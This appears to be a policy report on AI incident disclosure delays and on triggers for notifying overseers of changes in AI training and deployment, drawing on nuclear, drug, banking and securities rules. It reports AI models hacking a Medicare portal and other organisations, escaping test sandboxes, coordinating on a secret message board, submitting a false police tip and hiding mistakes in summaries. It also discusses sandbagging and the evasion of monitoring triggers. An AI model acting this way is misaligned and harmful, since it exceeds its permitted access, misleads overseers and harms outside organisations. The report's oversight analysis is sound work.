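| OpenAI model enters an Australian Medicare portal | 19 June | By 12 August | 10 September | 23 September | Up to 54 | At least 29 |
| OpenAI agents break into Hugging Face | Week to 13 July | After the break-in; earlier escapes seen by 26 May | — | 21 July | — | — (8 to 14 in all) |
| Anthropic models breach three organisations | From April | 23–30 July | — | 30 July | About 3 months for the earliest | Up to 7, to publication |
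| Anthropic model sends a false tip to Philadelphia police | 18 July | 28 September | 7 October | By 10 October | 72 | 9 |
| Anthropic model files 20 US visa applications | May and August (dates disputed) | — | 8 October | By 10 October | — | — |
| OpenAI model uploads a file so that it can cite it | October 2025 | 25 May | — | 16 September | About 7 months | 114 |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 hides mistakes in its summaries | During training | 9 July | — | 16 September | — | 69 |
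| OpenAI research model adds stray instructions to summaries | — | 9 August | — | 16 September | — | 38 |

The Medicare case has the fullest timeline, because the Australian government released almost 100 pages of emails and text messages about it. OpenAI had asked an internal model, running without the usual safeguards, to research medical spending. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reports that the model failed to get non-public data from one health agency, then hacked into a statistics portal at Services Australia, which runs Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. The breach happened early on 19 June in Australia, when it was still 18 June in San Francisco. (Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Australian Medicare Portal, Says Report* says the Prime Minister, Anthony Albanese, gave the date as 18 June.) OpenAI had documented the breach by 12 August and emailed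 Services Australia on 10 September, 83 days after it happened.

The email went to a mailbox for security tips from the public, and staff first saw it about a day and a half later. They confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September and took the portal offline that evening. The notification lag, counted to that evening, was 88 days. The Prime Minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute heard on 19 September, and only because a minister's staff had started telling people. By then the agency's security chief was planning to ask OpenAI not to publish anything without mutual agreement. Smalley and Greig (2026) point out in *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization* that the public found out on 23 September from Albanese, not OpenAI.

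OpenAI caused most of the delay, but the Australian side added five days before anyone shut anything down, and the body with the most relevant expertise was among the last to hear. A government that wants prompt notice has to give companies an address where someone reads messages as soon as they arrive.

The dates of the visa applications are less certain. During tests, an Anthropic model filed 20 incomplete forms on the State Department's live website. HuffPost Greece dates one to May 2026 and 19 to August 2026, and MeriTalk, citing the New York Times, puts all 20 between May and August 2026. PJ Media's *AI Filed 20 Visa Applications. Trump’s White House Wants Answers* (2026), citing a State Department official, dates the 19 to August 2025. Anthropic told the department on 8 October 2026, so the department learned of those 19 forms either five to ten weeks or more than 13 months after they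 were filed.

### Slow to notice, or slow to tell

A shorter deadline would have helped the Australians a little. If a 15-day limit like California's had applied and started on 12 August, notice would have arrived by 27 August, two weeks sooner than it did but still 69 days after the break-in.

An Anthropic model under test came across a website asking for tips about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia, invented a sighting near the scene and submitted it. A spam filter stopped the tip before it reached detectives. Police said that Anthropic found the submission on 28 September and told them on 7 October. On 9 October, President Trump's new Super Intelligence Force, which coordinates federal AI strategy, demanded that companies disclose incidents immediately. Immediate disclosure would have shortened the 81-day wait in this case by only nine days, because Anthropic did not know about the submission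 for the first 72.

Detection was also the main problem with Anthropic's three breaches. The company had told its models that they were in a simulation with no internet connection, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. Anthropic disclosed the breaches quickly, a week after it started to review its transcripts on 23 July. But the Office of Representative Casar complained to Anthropic that the earliest breach had by then gone unnoticed for about three months, and that nothing in the company's response suggested its own systems would ever have caught it.

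OpenAI's disclosure of the Hugging Face break-in prompted the search, which Anthropic began two days later. OpenAI's own review after Hugging Face also found the Medicare breach and activity at three other Australian public bodies. One disclosure therefore led two companies to discover several older incidents. Belfield's list of benefits does not include this practical argument for notice, which holds only if the notice reaches other developers or an overseer who can warn them.

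A company that reports everything it finds within a day can still leave out something important, because its search may miss it. Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts and flagged 9.2 million for closer review, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Missed Fourth Claude Network Breakout* reports that the first review missed a fourth breach, which Anthropic disclosed in September.

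OpenAI publicly disclosed its agents' break-in at Hugging Face within about two weeks, and Fortune (2026) reported on 26 August that the company had not known what the agents were doing there. But *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack* (Metz and Stone) reports that by 26 May an internal team had seen models under test use a software vulnerability to reach the open internet. The team did not recognise this as a reason to stop or to warn anyone. The public learned of it 92 days later, in OpenAI's incident report of 26 August, which conceded that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

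OpenAI's first account was also incomplete. By the end of July, OpenAI had found more affected outside organisations than it had initially reported, according to ThaiCERT's *OpenAI Discloses Additional Details on AI Model Test Escape* (2026). On 5 August, at a security conference, OpenAI described the agents' secret message board. A table with a single date for when the public learned makes OpenAI's disclosure look faster than it was, since people were still learning important details five weeks later.

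The clearest cases of slow reporting are the six smaller incidents that OpenAI published together on 16 September. Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception* gives discovery dates of 25 May, 9 July and 9 August for them, so OpenAI had known about them for 38 to 114 days. In one, a model answered a question about the names of large lakes, then uploaded its own file to the internet so it could cite it. This appears to be the episode that The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* dates to October 2025. If so, OpenAI took about seven months to discover it and nearly four more to publish it. A reporting deadline would have greatly shortened the wait between discovery and publication, but not the time OpenAI took to discover the incident.

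### What the companies said

OpenAI attributed the four weeks between finding the Medicare breach and reporting it to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. That explanation is less persuasive because the notice was wrong about credentials, such as passwords and keys. In its email of 10 September, OpenAI told Services Australia that it had found no evidence that credentials had been accessed. But its later statement, reproduced in IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026), listed credentials among the things the model had retrieved.

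OpenAI soon stopped defending the delay. It apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), and its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on 6 October that the response had not been good enough. OpenAI will now notify people before it fully understands a case, and it reported a later incident in New South Wales within 48 hours, according to The News International's *OpenAI admits ‘not good enough’ response to Australia government hacks* (2026). Notifying people early seems right, provided that OpenAI also sends corrections.

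OpenAI said that it had often held back the six smaller incidents until it could collect several examples in one report, or had saved them for the system card, the safety document that accompanies a new model (ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents* quotes the passage). This explanation is believable, and the delay would be normal for a research finding. But it also means that misbehaviour by an unreleased model could go unreported until the model's release, which might never happen.

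OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, published with the six reports, is meant to end these delays. Any employee can flag a case, and safety staff decide whether to publish it. OpenAI aims to publish simple cases within six business days and those that need a minor investigation within 12, but it set no timetable for complex ones, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour*. The Hugging Face incident would have been a complex case, by OpenAI's account in The Korea Times' *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior* (2026). Cases that involve third parties are also classed as complex and so have no deadline, although third parties have the most use for a prompt warning.

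The Medicare breach was not among the six, although OpenAI had known about it for at least five weeks. Two days after the framework came out, an aide to the responsible Australian minister asked Services Australia whether the breach fitted one of OpenAI's categories and whether the company was about to publish it.

Anthropic's defence is more about how serious the incidents were. It says it first searched for incidents as serious as the July breaches, found no more, and then widened the search to lesser cases such as the false tip. It also says the lesser cases had minimal real-world impact, and that in Philadelphia the model seemed to be producing example content, not trying to mislead anyone. Looking for the worst cases first is sensible and explains some of the late discoveries. It is a weaker explanation for the nine days after 28 September, because by then Anthropic presumably knew what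 the model had sent and to whom.

### Cases that never came out

Each wait in the table ends when the incident was disclosed, so the table omits incidents that nobody has disclosed, however long ago they happened. The real waits are therefore probably longer than the table suggests.

At least one incident nearly stayed hidden from outsiders. OpenAI's agents left roughly 17,000 posts on DSEwiki, a German wiki for software developers that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. Outside researchers rebuilt the deleted pages from the edit history and published their findings on 4 September. OpenAI acknowledged the next day that it had not disclosed the episode, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that the researchers inferred from the evidence that OpenAI staff had probably found out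 and shut the agents down. If they are right, OpenAI had detected the incident and chose not to report it, and outsiders would never have learned of it without the researchers.

There may be other incidents that have not been disclosed. The Office of Senator Blumenthal (2026) quoted an OpenAI employee who had told Time magazine that the Hugging Face break-in felt like "a big warning shot" from the outside. The employee also spoke of related incidents inside the company. Anthropic said that the missing filters on its contractor chats made it more likely that there were similar problems it did not know about. OpenAI cautioned that its six reports do not indicate how often such behaviour occurs.

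The selection also distorts the comparison between companies. Anthropic has several entries in the table partly because it read through hundreds of millions of transcripts. A developer that never searched its transcripts would have no entries and would appear to have the best record. The Indian Express mentions that Meta and Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, also reported incidents months late, so the two companies in the table are not the only ones that reported late. Because much of the evidence comes from searches that began in July 2026, the long detection times partly reflect a backlog. Companies that now monitor their models as they run may find new incidents sooner.

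None of this helps much with changes of method. An incident usually leaves traces on another organisation's computers. After Services Australia received OpenAI's email, its staff could check their own server logs to see whether the model had done only what the company claimed. But when OpenAI accidentally graded its models' reasoning, nobody outside the company had a log to check.

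## How other regulated industries decide which changes to report

Reactor operators and drug makers, like AI developers, can change their methods without outsiders noticing. Regulators in several older industries address this through graded notice. The firm categorizes each change by how much it could matter, and that category determines whether the firm must get approval first, tell the regulator beforehand, tell it afterwards, or keep a record that an inspector can ask to see. For example, a European bank that redesigns the model behind its mortgage lending must wait for permission. An American drug company that embosses a code on an ordinary tablet reports the change in its next annual report.

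Requiring approval goes further than requiring notice, but notice rules are hard to study without approval rules, because a firm that misjudges a change may send a notice when it needed permission.

| Industry | Approval first | Notice before the change | Report afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear reactors (US) | If the change meets any of eight criteria or alters the licence's technical specifications | None | Summary at least every 24 months |
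| Bank credit-risk models (EU) | Listed changes, or a large enough fall in measured risk | Two months | At least once a year |
| Medicines (US) | "Substantial potential" to harm the product | 30 days, or none for some improvements | Next annual report |
| Stock exchanges and similar firms (US) | None under this rule | Planned changes go in a quarterly report | The same quarterly report |

### Tests that call for judgement

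The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses a reactor partly on the strength of a safety analysis report, in which the operator describes the plant and its procedures and analyses how it would cope with accidents. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 50.59 Changes, tests, and experiments*, the operator can alter what the report describes without asking, provided that the licence's technical specifications stay the same and the change meets none of eight criteria. The operator needs a licence amendment before it makes a change that would:

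- cause "more than a minimal increase" in the frequency or the consequences of an accident that the report analyses, or in the likelihood or the consequences of a malfunction in safety equipment (four criteria)
- make possible a new type of accident, or a malfunction with a different result (two criteria)
- exceed or alter a design limit for the barriers that hold in radioactive material
- depart from a method of evaluation that the report used in its safety analyses.

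The rule also covers experiments that use equipment outside the limits in the report, so an operator cannot avoid it by calling a change a test.

If a change meets none of the criteria, the operator writes an evaluation explaining why and keeps it on file. At least every 24 months, it sends the NRC brief descriptions of these changes and summaries of the evaluations. That interval is reasonable for a plant that runs for decades, but an AI developer could train and retire several models in two years. The written evaluation would suit AI development better, because the developer would have to give reasons at the time of the change, and an inspector could dispute them later.

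The criterion about methods of evaluation addresses a problem that arises when an operator modifies its plant and also adopts a new way of calculating the risk. If the new figure is lower, the plant may be safer, or the new method may simply produce lower figures. NRC staff concluded in 1997 that operators had to analyse the plant before and after the change with the same valid method. An AI developer has the same problem if it replaces its safety tests while it changes its training.

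The NRC wrote the present criteria because operators had applied the earlier ones inconsistently, but what counts as "minimal" is still open to argument. The NRC's proposed rule, *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, would let an operator show that an increase is minimal with a probabilistic risk assessment, a model that estimates how often the reactor core would suffer damage and how often a large early release of radioactive material would follow. The operator would still have to preserve safety margins and backup layers of protection, and could use only a risk model that the NRC had accepted in an earlier application. The assessment would help with only two of the eight criteria, those on the frequency of accidents and the likelihood of malfunctions.

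For medicines, the Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 314.70 Supplements and other changes to an approved NDA* requires a company to notify the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) of every change to the conditions in an approved new drug application. The company sorts the changes by whether they have a substantial, moderate or minimal potential to harm the drug's identity, strength, quality, purity or potency. These terms are no more precise than the NRC's, but the rule clarifies them with examples. A maker of a protein drug needs approval to use a new source of cells. It needs only to give notice if it installs a machine of a different design that doesn't affect the process. If the new machine has the same design and operating principles as the old one, the company can simply include the change in its annual report.

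The Securities and Exchange Commission's (SEC) *Regulation SCI* (2014) requires stock exchanges, clearing agencies and some other trading firms to set their own "reasonable written criteria" for which changes to their systems are material, and to report changes according to those criteria. This suits firms whose technology differs, and it could suit AI developers for the same reason. However, two exchanges can classify the same change differently, and a firm that wants to report less can define "material" narrowly. The SEC can at least challenge the criteria, because they are written down.

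### A test in numbers

Many EU banks use their own models to estimate how likely borrowers are to default and how much the bank would then lose. These estimates determine the bank's risk-weighted exposure, a total in which riskier loans count for more, and the bank must hold capital in proportion to that total. A bank can therefore save capital by changing a model so that its loans look safer. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) No 529/2014* (2014) sets thresholds for falls in this total and ignores rises:

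- The bank needs permission if the change cuts risk-weighted exposure by 15% or more for the loans that the model covers, or by 1.5% for the whole banking group.
- It must give two months' notice if the change cuts the figure by at least 5% for the loans that the model covers.
- It can report other changes afterwards, at least once a year.

The regulation also lists types of change that belong in a higher category whatever their size.

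To calculate the percentage fall for one model, the bank divides the drop in exposure caused by the change by the exposure before the change. For the group-wide figure, it divides the same drop by the group's total exposure. Both calculations use the same loans on the same date, so a reduction in lending is not counted as an effect of the model change.

Suppose a bank has a group total of €200 billion, of which its mortgage model accounts for €30 billion. The table shows three possible changes to that model, assuming none is on the lists.

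| Mortgage exposure after the change | Fall for mortgages | Fall for the group | What the bank must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| €29.1 billion | 3% | 0.45% | Report afterwards |
| €28.2 billion | 6% | 0.9% | Give two months' notice |
| €26.7 billion | 11% | 1.65% | Get permission |

An 11% fall is well short of the 15% threshold, but the bank still needs permission because mortgages are a large part of its business. If it made the same change in two steps of €1.65 billion, each step would cut the mortgage figure by under 6% and the group figure by about 0.8%, and on its own would need only notice. The regulation therefore forbids banks from splitting a material change into smaller ones, and requires them to choose the highest possible category if in doubt.

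A threshold like this would miss a bank's switch from a simple formula to a neural network if the capital requirement stayed the same, even though supervisors might find the new model much harder to understand. In its *Final Report on RTS on assessing materiality of IRB model changes* (2026), the European Banking Authority proposes revising the regulation to require permission for that switch regardless of its effect on capital, on the grounds that such a model is harder to interpret and challenge. AI developers will face similar cases, in which a model trained by a new method gets the same test scores as its predecessor.

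### Time to object

Advance notice of a change is most useful if the regulator can act before the change takes effect. A drug company that makes a moderate change must wait 30 days after the FDA receives its notice before distributing the product. If the FDA replies within that time that the change needs approval or that information is missing, the company must hold the product back. If the FDA doesn't reply, the company can proceed, but the agency may still disapprove the change later and order the company to stop. During the two-month notice period in the bank rule, supervisors can similarly oppose a change by reclassifying it as material, and the bank then needs their permission.

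Some improvements don't require a waiting period. A drug company that tightens its manufacturing controls or adds a warning to the label can usually distribute the product as soon as the FDA receives the notice. Similarly, the EBA proposes that banks give two months' notice before loosening the checks they run on their own models, but be allowed to report stricter checks afterwards. AI developers would benefit from the same distinction. Under such a rule, OpenAI could have added its whole-session monitor to the long-running model immediately and reported it later, but would have had to notify an overseer before removing it.

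The SEC first proposed that exchanges give 30 days' notice of material systems changes, but its final rule requires quarterly reports instead, according to JD Supra's *SEC Adopts Regulation Systems Compliance and Integrity*. Each report is due within 30 days after the end of a quarter and covers changes in the previous, current and next quarters. This works well for changes planned months ahead. But an exchange that decides on a change in early February, after filing its January report, and makes it that same week can wait until 30 April to report it.

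The same rule sets a much shorter deadline for incidents. Once a responsible manager has good reason to conclude that a significant outage or intrusion has happened, the exchange must tell the SEC immediately and follow up in writing within 24 hours. The SEC could therefore hear about an outage the same day but learn of the software change that caused it nearly three months later, unless the exchange mentioned the change in its incident notice. An exchange that finds a material error or omission in a quarterly report must promptly send a correction, which addresses the problem in the surveillance cases, where wrong descriptions persisted for years.

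### Approving changes in advance

A company that changes its methods every week cannot wait 30 days each time. The medicines rule partly solves this by letting a company agree on a protocol with the FDA beforehand. The protocol describes a type of manufacturing change the company expects to make, the tests it will run each time, and the results that would show the change has not harmed the drug. If the FDA approves the protocol, it may let the company report changes of that type in a lower category. A change that would otherwise need approval might then need only a notice.

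The NRC proposes something similar for the methods that reactor operators use in their safety analyses. An operator now generally needs a licence amendment to use a new method, even a more accurate one, unless the NRC has already approved it for that purpose. Under the proposal, the NRC would instead approve the operator's programme for checking whether its models are credible, and the operator could then change methods within that programme without further approval. The NRC expects this to be especially useful for new reactor designs, which start with little operating data and whose methods will need updating as data come in. The NRC rules out a single generic programme because the physics and modelling assumptions differ too much between reactors.

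AI developers resemble the builders of new reactors in this respect, and advance approval looks attractive for routine work. A developer might agree that it can retrain a coding agent on fresh data without separate notice, provided that the agent's permissions stay the same and it passes a fixed set of tests. This arrangement depends on the quality of the tests. The FDA can rely on protocols because chemists know how to measure purity and potency. OpenAI's tests missed some of what its long-running model later did, so an overseer who had approved those tests as a protocol would have missed it too. Advance approval might be acceptable for small changes to a well-understood system, but it would be a poor way to handle a longer period of unsupervised work or a new kind of reward.

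### When a firm puts a change in the wrong category

In all these regimes, the firm is the first to decide how important its own change is, and it usually has a financial reason to choose the lower category. Boeing's 737 MAX airliner is a notorious example of the harm that can result. Its flight-control function, MCAS, automatically pushed the aircraft's nose down if a sensor indicated that it was too high. Boeing first designed MCAS to work only in unusual high-speed manoeuvres, where it could move the horizontal stabiliser, part of the tail, by about 0.6 degrees. In 2016 Boeing extended it to low speeds, where it could move the stabiliser by about 2.5 degrees each time. False readings from a single sensor triggered MCAS on flights in Indonesia in October 2018 and Ethiopia in March 2019. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people.

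The misclassification began before the 2016 change. Investigators for the US House transportation committee found minutes of a 2013 meeting at which Boeing staff discussed how to describe MCAS. The staff reasoned that if they emphasised that it was a new function, it might need more certification work and pilots might need more training. They preferred to describe it to outsiders as an addition to an existing system that adjusted the aircraft's trim.

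The Department of Transportation's inspector general reported in 2020 that flight-test staff at the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) knew that Boeing had made MCAS more powerful. But key certification engineers, and the staff who decided how much training pilots needed, told the inspector general that they had not known. The FAA had also agreed to Boeing's request to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual.

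A better test might have caught the change. Under the nuclear criteria, a company must consider whether a malfunction could now have worse consequences, regardless of whether the function is new or what the company calls it. A roughly fourfold increase in how far MCAS could move the stabiliser would be hard to describe as minimal. But no wording can make a company answer honestly, and even a good test would not have helped the FAA's training specialists if the agency's test pilots had not passed the answer on to them. An AI developer could make the same mistake if it gave an agent the power to merge code and described the change as an update to a coding tool the overseer already knows. The overseer might learn of the new permission from one engineer while the official responsible for assessing it still relied on the old description.

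The bank rule partly protects against this. A bank in doubt must choose the higher category, and supervisors who disagree with its choice can reclassify a change during the two months' notice. The EBA also proposes that a bank's internal validation staff, who check its models, should assess the category. The bank would still have an interest in the answer, but someone who did not build the model would have reviewed it.

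### Too many changes for supervisors to review

If regulators respond to misclassification by requiring approval for more changes, they may not have enough staff to review them. The EBA reports that this has happened in banking, based on ten years of experience with the existing rule. Supervisors spent so much time on requests to approve model changes that they had less time to investigate problems they had noticed themselves. Banks waited too long for answers and could not tell when they could use a new model, so the rule delayed improvements to the models it was meant to keep sound.

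The EBA proposes to keep the numerical thresholds and shorten the list of changes that need permission regardless of size. The list would still include a fundamental redesign of a model, certain changes to the definition of default and some changes in how the bank quantifies risk. Many other changes that now need permission would require only two months' notice unless they crossed a threshold. Banks would have to explain in more detail why they were making each change and how they had classified it. The draft still needs the European Commission's endorsement, and the existing regulation applies in the meantime.

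This evidence concerns the burden of approvals, and the EBA treats notice as the less burdensome alternative, which is encouraging for a duty on AI developers that requires only notice. But notice saves effort only if supervisors can read most notices quickly. If the notices are long and any of them might conceal a serious change, supervisors will have to either review them as thoroughly as applications or let the two months run out without a thorough review.

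### Notice as a hidden veto

Companies have the opposite worry, that a duty to give notice will turn into a need for permission. Britain's Investigatory Powers (Amendment) Act 2024 lets the government order telecommunications operators, including messaging services, to give notice before they make technical changes, such as strengthening encryption, that would make it harder for them to help with lawful surveillance.

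In January 2024, while the bill was before Parliament, Apple objected that Britain could use it to secretly veto new security features for users worldwide. The government replied that a duty to notify gave it no power to block a change. A notice does not block anything by itself, but British ministers already had a separate power to order operators to maintain the technical ability to hand over data. If they hear about a new form of encryption before its launch, they have time to use that power.

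Whether notice works as a veto therefore depends on what else the overseer can do. An AI regulator with no power to stop a training run could do little more than ask questions about a notice, whereas one that could issue emergency orders might use every notice to start negotiating. Lawmakers might want that, but they should decide it openly. If they want only notice, they could set a fixed period like the FDA's, after which the developer can go ahead unless the overseer has replied, and specify the grounds on which the overseer may object. The British power also differs from safety regulation because its purpose is to protect the government's own access to data. Apple's objection is weaker against a regulator that wants to know whether a company is weakening its safeguards.

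### What AI oversight would have to build

The nuclear, medicines and banking rules each start from a safety analysis report, drug application or rating model that the regulator has approved. A firm can therefore decide whether a practice is new by comparing it with what the regulator approved. The surveillance court's rules left "new" undefined, and AI regulation has the same gap, because developers publish safety frameworks and system cards, but no regulator has approved these as a full account of how they train and use their models. Regulation SCI suggests that a duty to report changes can work without an approved baseline if firms write down their own criteria for which changes to report. An AI developer's first notice could describe its current methods in full, and later notices could report departures from that description.

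The baseline also needs a rule for small changes that add up. The nuclear rule treats earlier changes as part of the safety analysis report, so an operator compares each new change with the plant as already modified. On that reading, a long series of minimal increases could take a plant some way from its original state without triggering an amendment. An AI developer could drift in the same way, but faster, by extending an agent's permissions a little each month. Comparing each change with both the last notice and the original description would reveal the drift.

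AI developers lack measures of risk as stable as those in banking and nuclear power. A bank can run its old and new models on the same loans and compare the results in euros, and a reactor operator can estimate the frequency of core damage. But when Anthropic corrected its risk rating from "very low" to "low", outsiders could not tell how large a change that was, or whether another company would have made it. For now, a numerical threshold for changes of method would have to rely on something easier to count, such as how many hours a model works without human review, which may track the risk only loosely.

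Finally, someone has to check how firms classify their changes. The NRC's *10 CFR 50.59 Changes, Tests and Experiments* (2001), a chapter of its inspection manual, sets out which changes need a written evaluation and which need approval in advance, which gives inspectors a common standard for judging an operator's decision. AI overseers would have to train such inspectors while the methods they inspect keep changing. The SEC has firms do some of the checking themselves. When it adopted Regulation SCI, it required each firm to have objective, qualified people review its systems at least once a year and to send the SEC the resulting report. Mondaq's *SEC Adopts Regulation Systems Compliance and Integrity* notes that the SEC had also proposed giving itself direct access to the firms' systems but dropped the idea. An AI overseer short of engineers could ask for the same kind of annual review,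 although it would then depend on reviewers the company had chosen.

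## Which changes should trigger notice

An AI developer changes something about its models almost every day, and an overseer would have no use for most of those changes. The trigger for notice could be the computing power that goes into a model, a measured change in what the model can do, the use of a method on a named list, a change in how staff use the model, or a change that undermines the company's own argument that the model is safe. Three cases help to compare them:

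- **Case A:** the reward process, which used to score only a model's answers and actions, gets access to its chain of thought.
- **Case B:** the company lets its internal agents merge changes into the training pipeline without human review.
- **Case C:** the company retrains a model on newer data and leaves the rest of the recipe alone.

An overseer would want to hear about cases A and B. Case A could teach a model to hide bad reasoning, a risk OpenAI tries to avoid. In case B, a mistake or sabotage by one model could reach its successor before a person had looked at it. Case C is normally harmless, and reporting it would mostly waste time. A good trigger would cover A and B and exclude C, but none of the five does this reliably by itself.

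### Computing power and planned training runs

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) describes 10²⁶ floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of training, as the emerging standard for extra scrutiny. Belfield would prefer regulators to look at capabilities and risks directly, but they often learn what a model can do only after the company has trained or even released it. Before a training run starts, however, the company knows roughly how much computing power it will need.

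Belfield therefore proposes that companies notify the government of every frontier training run they plan. As models became more dangerous, the notice could grow into a structured argument that the run is acceptably safe, and eventually into a request for permission, like those that regulators already require for rocket launches and some high-risk biological experiments. Notice is useful even without prior approval, and it should take little effort, because when he wrote, only a few companies could carry out such runs, and only once or twice a year.

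Computing power is also the easiest trigger for an outsider to verify, because large data centres are hard to hide. In his paper on what to share before training, Belfield suggests that regulators also check whether a company's figures for a run's length, computing power, dataset size and expected capability are consistent with one another. Scaling laws, which predict a model's performance from the resources used to train it, imply that they should be. If they aren't, the regulator can ask the company why.

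A regulator would not learn from any of this what the run rewards the model for doing. The trigger also depends on computing power continuing to drive progress, and Belfield accepts that his scheme would be much less attractive if algorithms improved significantly or companies learned to spread a run across many sites. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a blueprint for a US federal law from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, uses the 10²⁶ threshold to help decide which developers to cover, but calls computing power "an imperfect proxy for capability". The group wants regulators to review the figure regularly and eventually define frontier models by what they can do. Until then, a company could stay just below the threshold, or divide its training into several runs and argue that each one counts separately.

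### Measured capability

*Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) proposes a capability trigger for changes that companies make to models already on the market. A change would count as substantial if it moved the model's benchmark scores past a set threshold, significantly altered what the model refuses to do, or gave it a new dangerous capability. The company would then have to evaluate the model again. The paper also proposes a more sensitive test for "drift", which compares the model's answers to the same large set of prompts before and after a change. Enough drift would require the company to update its documentation. The paper's numerical thresholds are only illustrations.

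Only the company or an evaluator it lets in could run the same tests on internal models. The evaluator would also have to know that the model under test is the one in use. Abraham and Bucknall examined nine companies that sell access to their own models and found none that lets an outsider confirm this. One of them, DeepSeek, kept the name deepseek-chat for nineteen months while the model behind it went through ten documented releases. A duty to report each newly named model would not have covered those changes.

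A bigger drawback for a notification duty is that capability tests come late, because a company has to train a model before testing it. Overseers can also learn little from the tests about what staff allow the model to do. Charnock and colleagues note that the benchmarks most relevant to automated AI research are hard to run reliably, and that the best models may score close to the maximum on them, so a real improvement might barely change the score.

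Companies could avoid the trigger by tuning a model to the known tests while its behaviour changed elsewhere. Abraham and Bucknall think that rotating the tests, or letting qualified outsiders use secret ones, would reduce this problem without removing it. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) warns that a model could also distort the result by sandbagging, which means deliberately doing badly on a test to hide what it can do.

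### A list of named methods

A regulator could instead publish a list of training methods that require notice. Delaney and colleagues propose something close to this, though not a full list. Their reporting scheme covers a model if, among other possible criteria, the company trained it "in a novel way that makes misalignment harder to rule out". Misalignment means pursuing aims that the developer did not intend. Their example is a model that reasons in vector space, passing strings of numbers from one step to the next instead of words that a person could read.

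An entry for case A might cover any reward process that receives all or part of the chain of thought. An inspector could settle whether a process does this by looking at the training code and a sample of what the grader received. Outsiders without that access could not check. The company would have less room to dispute this than to dispute whether risk has increased.

A list covers only the methods its drafters thought of, and companies can find ways around its wording. If an entry covered only graders that see the chain of thought, a company could have a second model summarise the reasoning and give the grader the summary. The training pressure would be much the same, but the company could claim that the grader never saw the original.

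### A change in how staff use models

Case B needs no new training method and no extra computing power, so a duty has to cover the deployment method to catch it. In their scheme for public models, Abraham and Bucknall would similarly have companies log and disclose changes to tool access, system prompts (the standing instructions given to a model), safety filters and several other components, because many important changes happen outside the model's weights. They add that European guidance on when a modified model needs fresh scrutiny has an indicative threshold based on computing power and does not address many of these changes.

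The company should already have much of the evidence. Access settings record what an agent can do, and the software that manages a codebase normally records who approved each change. But regulators cannot see internal use from outside, as Kwon and Casper stress. An overseer would therefore need the right to inspect these records, or someone on site who has that right.

Records of human review can also be misleading. Suppose an engineer approves 400 changes written by agents in an eight-hour day. The log would list a human reviewer for every change, but the engineer would have had only 72 seconds for each on average. A company could avoid reporting case B by having someone approve changes without reading them.

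A trigger based on use also misses changes in the model itself. If a company replaced the model behind an agent with a far more capable one and kept the same permissions, the agent's stated use would not change, but it might be able to exploit a permission that had been harmless before.

### A change that invalidates the safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a given use of a system is acceptably safe. Delaney and colleagues want companies to write one for their riskiest internal models and to report when it no longer holds. They organise the argument around means, motive and opportunity: whether a model could cause serious harm covertly, whether it is inclined to, and whether its permissions and the company's monitoring would give it the chance. They ask the same questions about employees who might misuse a model.

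Under their scheme, the company first considers whether an internal system poses a higher risk than anything it has released to the public, for instance because it is more capable, has fewer safeguards, or was trained in a new way. If so, the company checks whether the risk from means, motive or opportunity has grown since its last report. Any increase calls for an updated safety case, as does a significant unforeseen incident. If nothing has changed, a routine quarterly report is enough. Adding a single tool or rewording a system prompt does not count by itself, though the company may have to report several small changes that add up.

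The main advantage of this trigger is that it can cover methods nobody has invented yet. A regulator does not have to predict which techniques will make models harder to monitor, because the company has to reconsider its argument when one does. The trigger also excludes most trivial changes without anyone having to list them.

It is the hardest of the five to verify, however. An overseer would need the safety case itself and enough knowledge of the system to notice that a premise had failed. The company writes the argument and judges whether it still holds, so it has an incentive to make claims that few changes would contradict. For example, "our monitoring would detect sabotage" can be defended after many more changes than "an engineer reads every change to the training code".

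Charnock and colleagues support this kind of trigger but would add to it. They argue that a company should report each new use of an internal model on a privileged task, such as generating training data or evaluating other models, even if it thinks the old safety case covers the risk. Otherwise, significant uses might go unrecorded. This is a sound addition, because an overseer may want to dispute whether the old case covers the new use, and it can't do so without knowing about the use. They concede that such changes may be frequent and that companies might rush their reports or fill them in badly.

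### How the triggers handle the three cases

The table assumes that cases A and B leave the computing power used for training unchanged, and that the list of named methods covers only training.

| Trigger | A: reward process sees the chain of thought | B: agents merge changes without review | C: routine data refresh |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power | No notice of the change itself | No | Yes, if the refresh needs a full-size run |
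| Measured capability | Probably not | No | Only if the results move far enough |
| Named methods | Yes, if listed | No | No |
| Change in use | No | Yes | No |
| Safety case invalidated | Depends on what the case relies on | Yes, if the case relies on human review | Normally no |

Computing power is the worst trigger, because it could require notice of the harmless case but not of the other two. A company in case A might already have notified the government of a large training run, but the notice would be the same whether or not the grader could see the model's reasoning.

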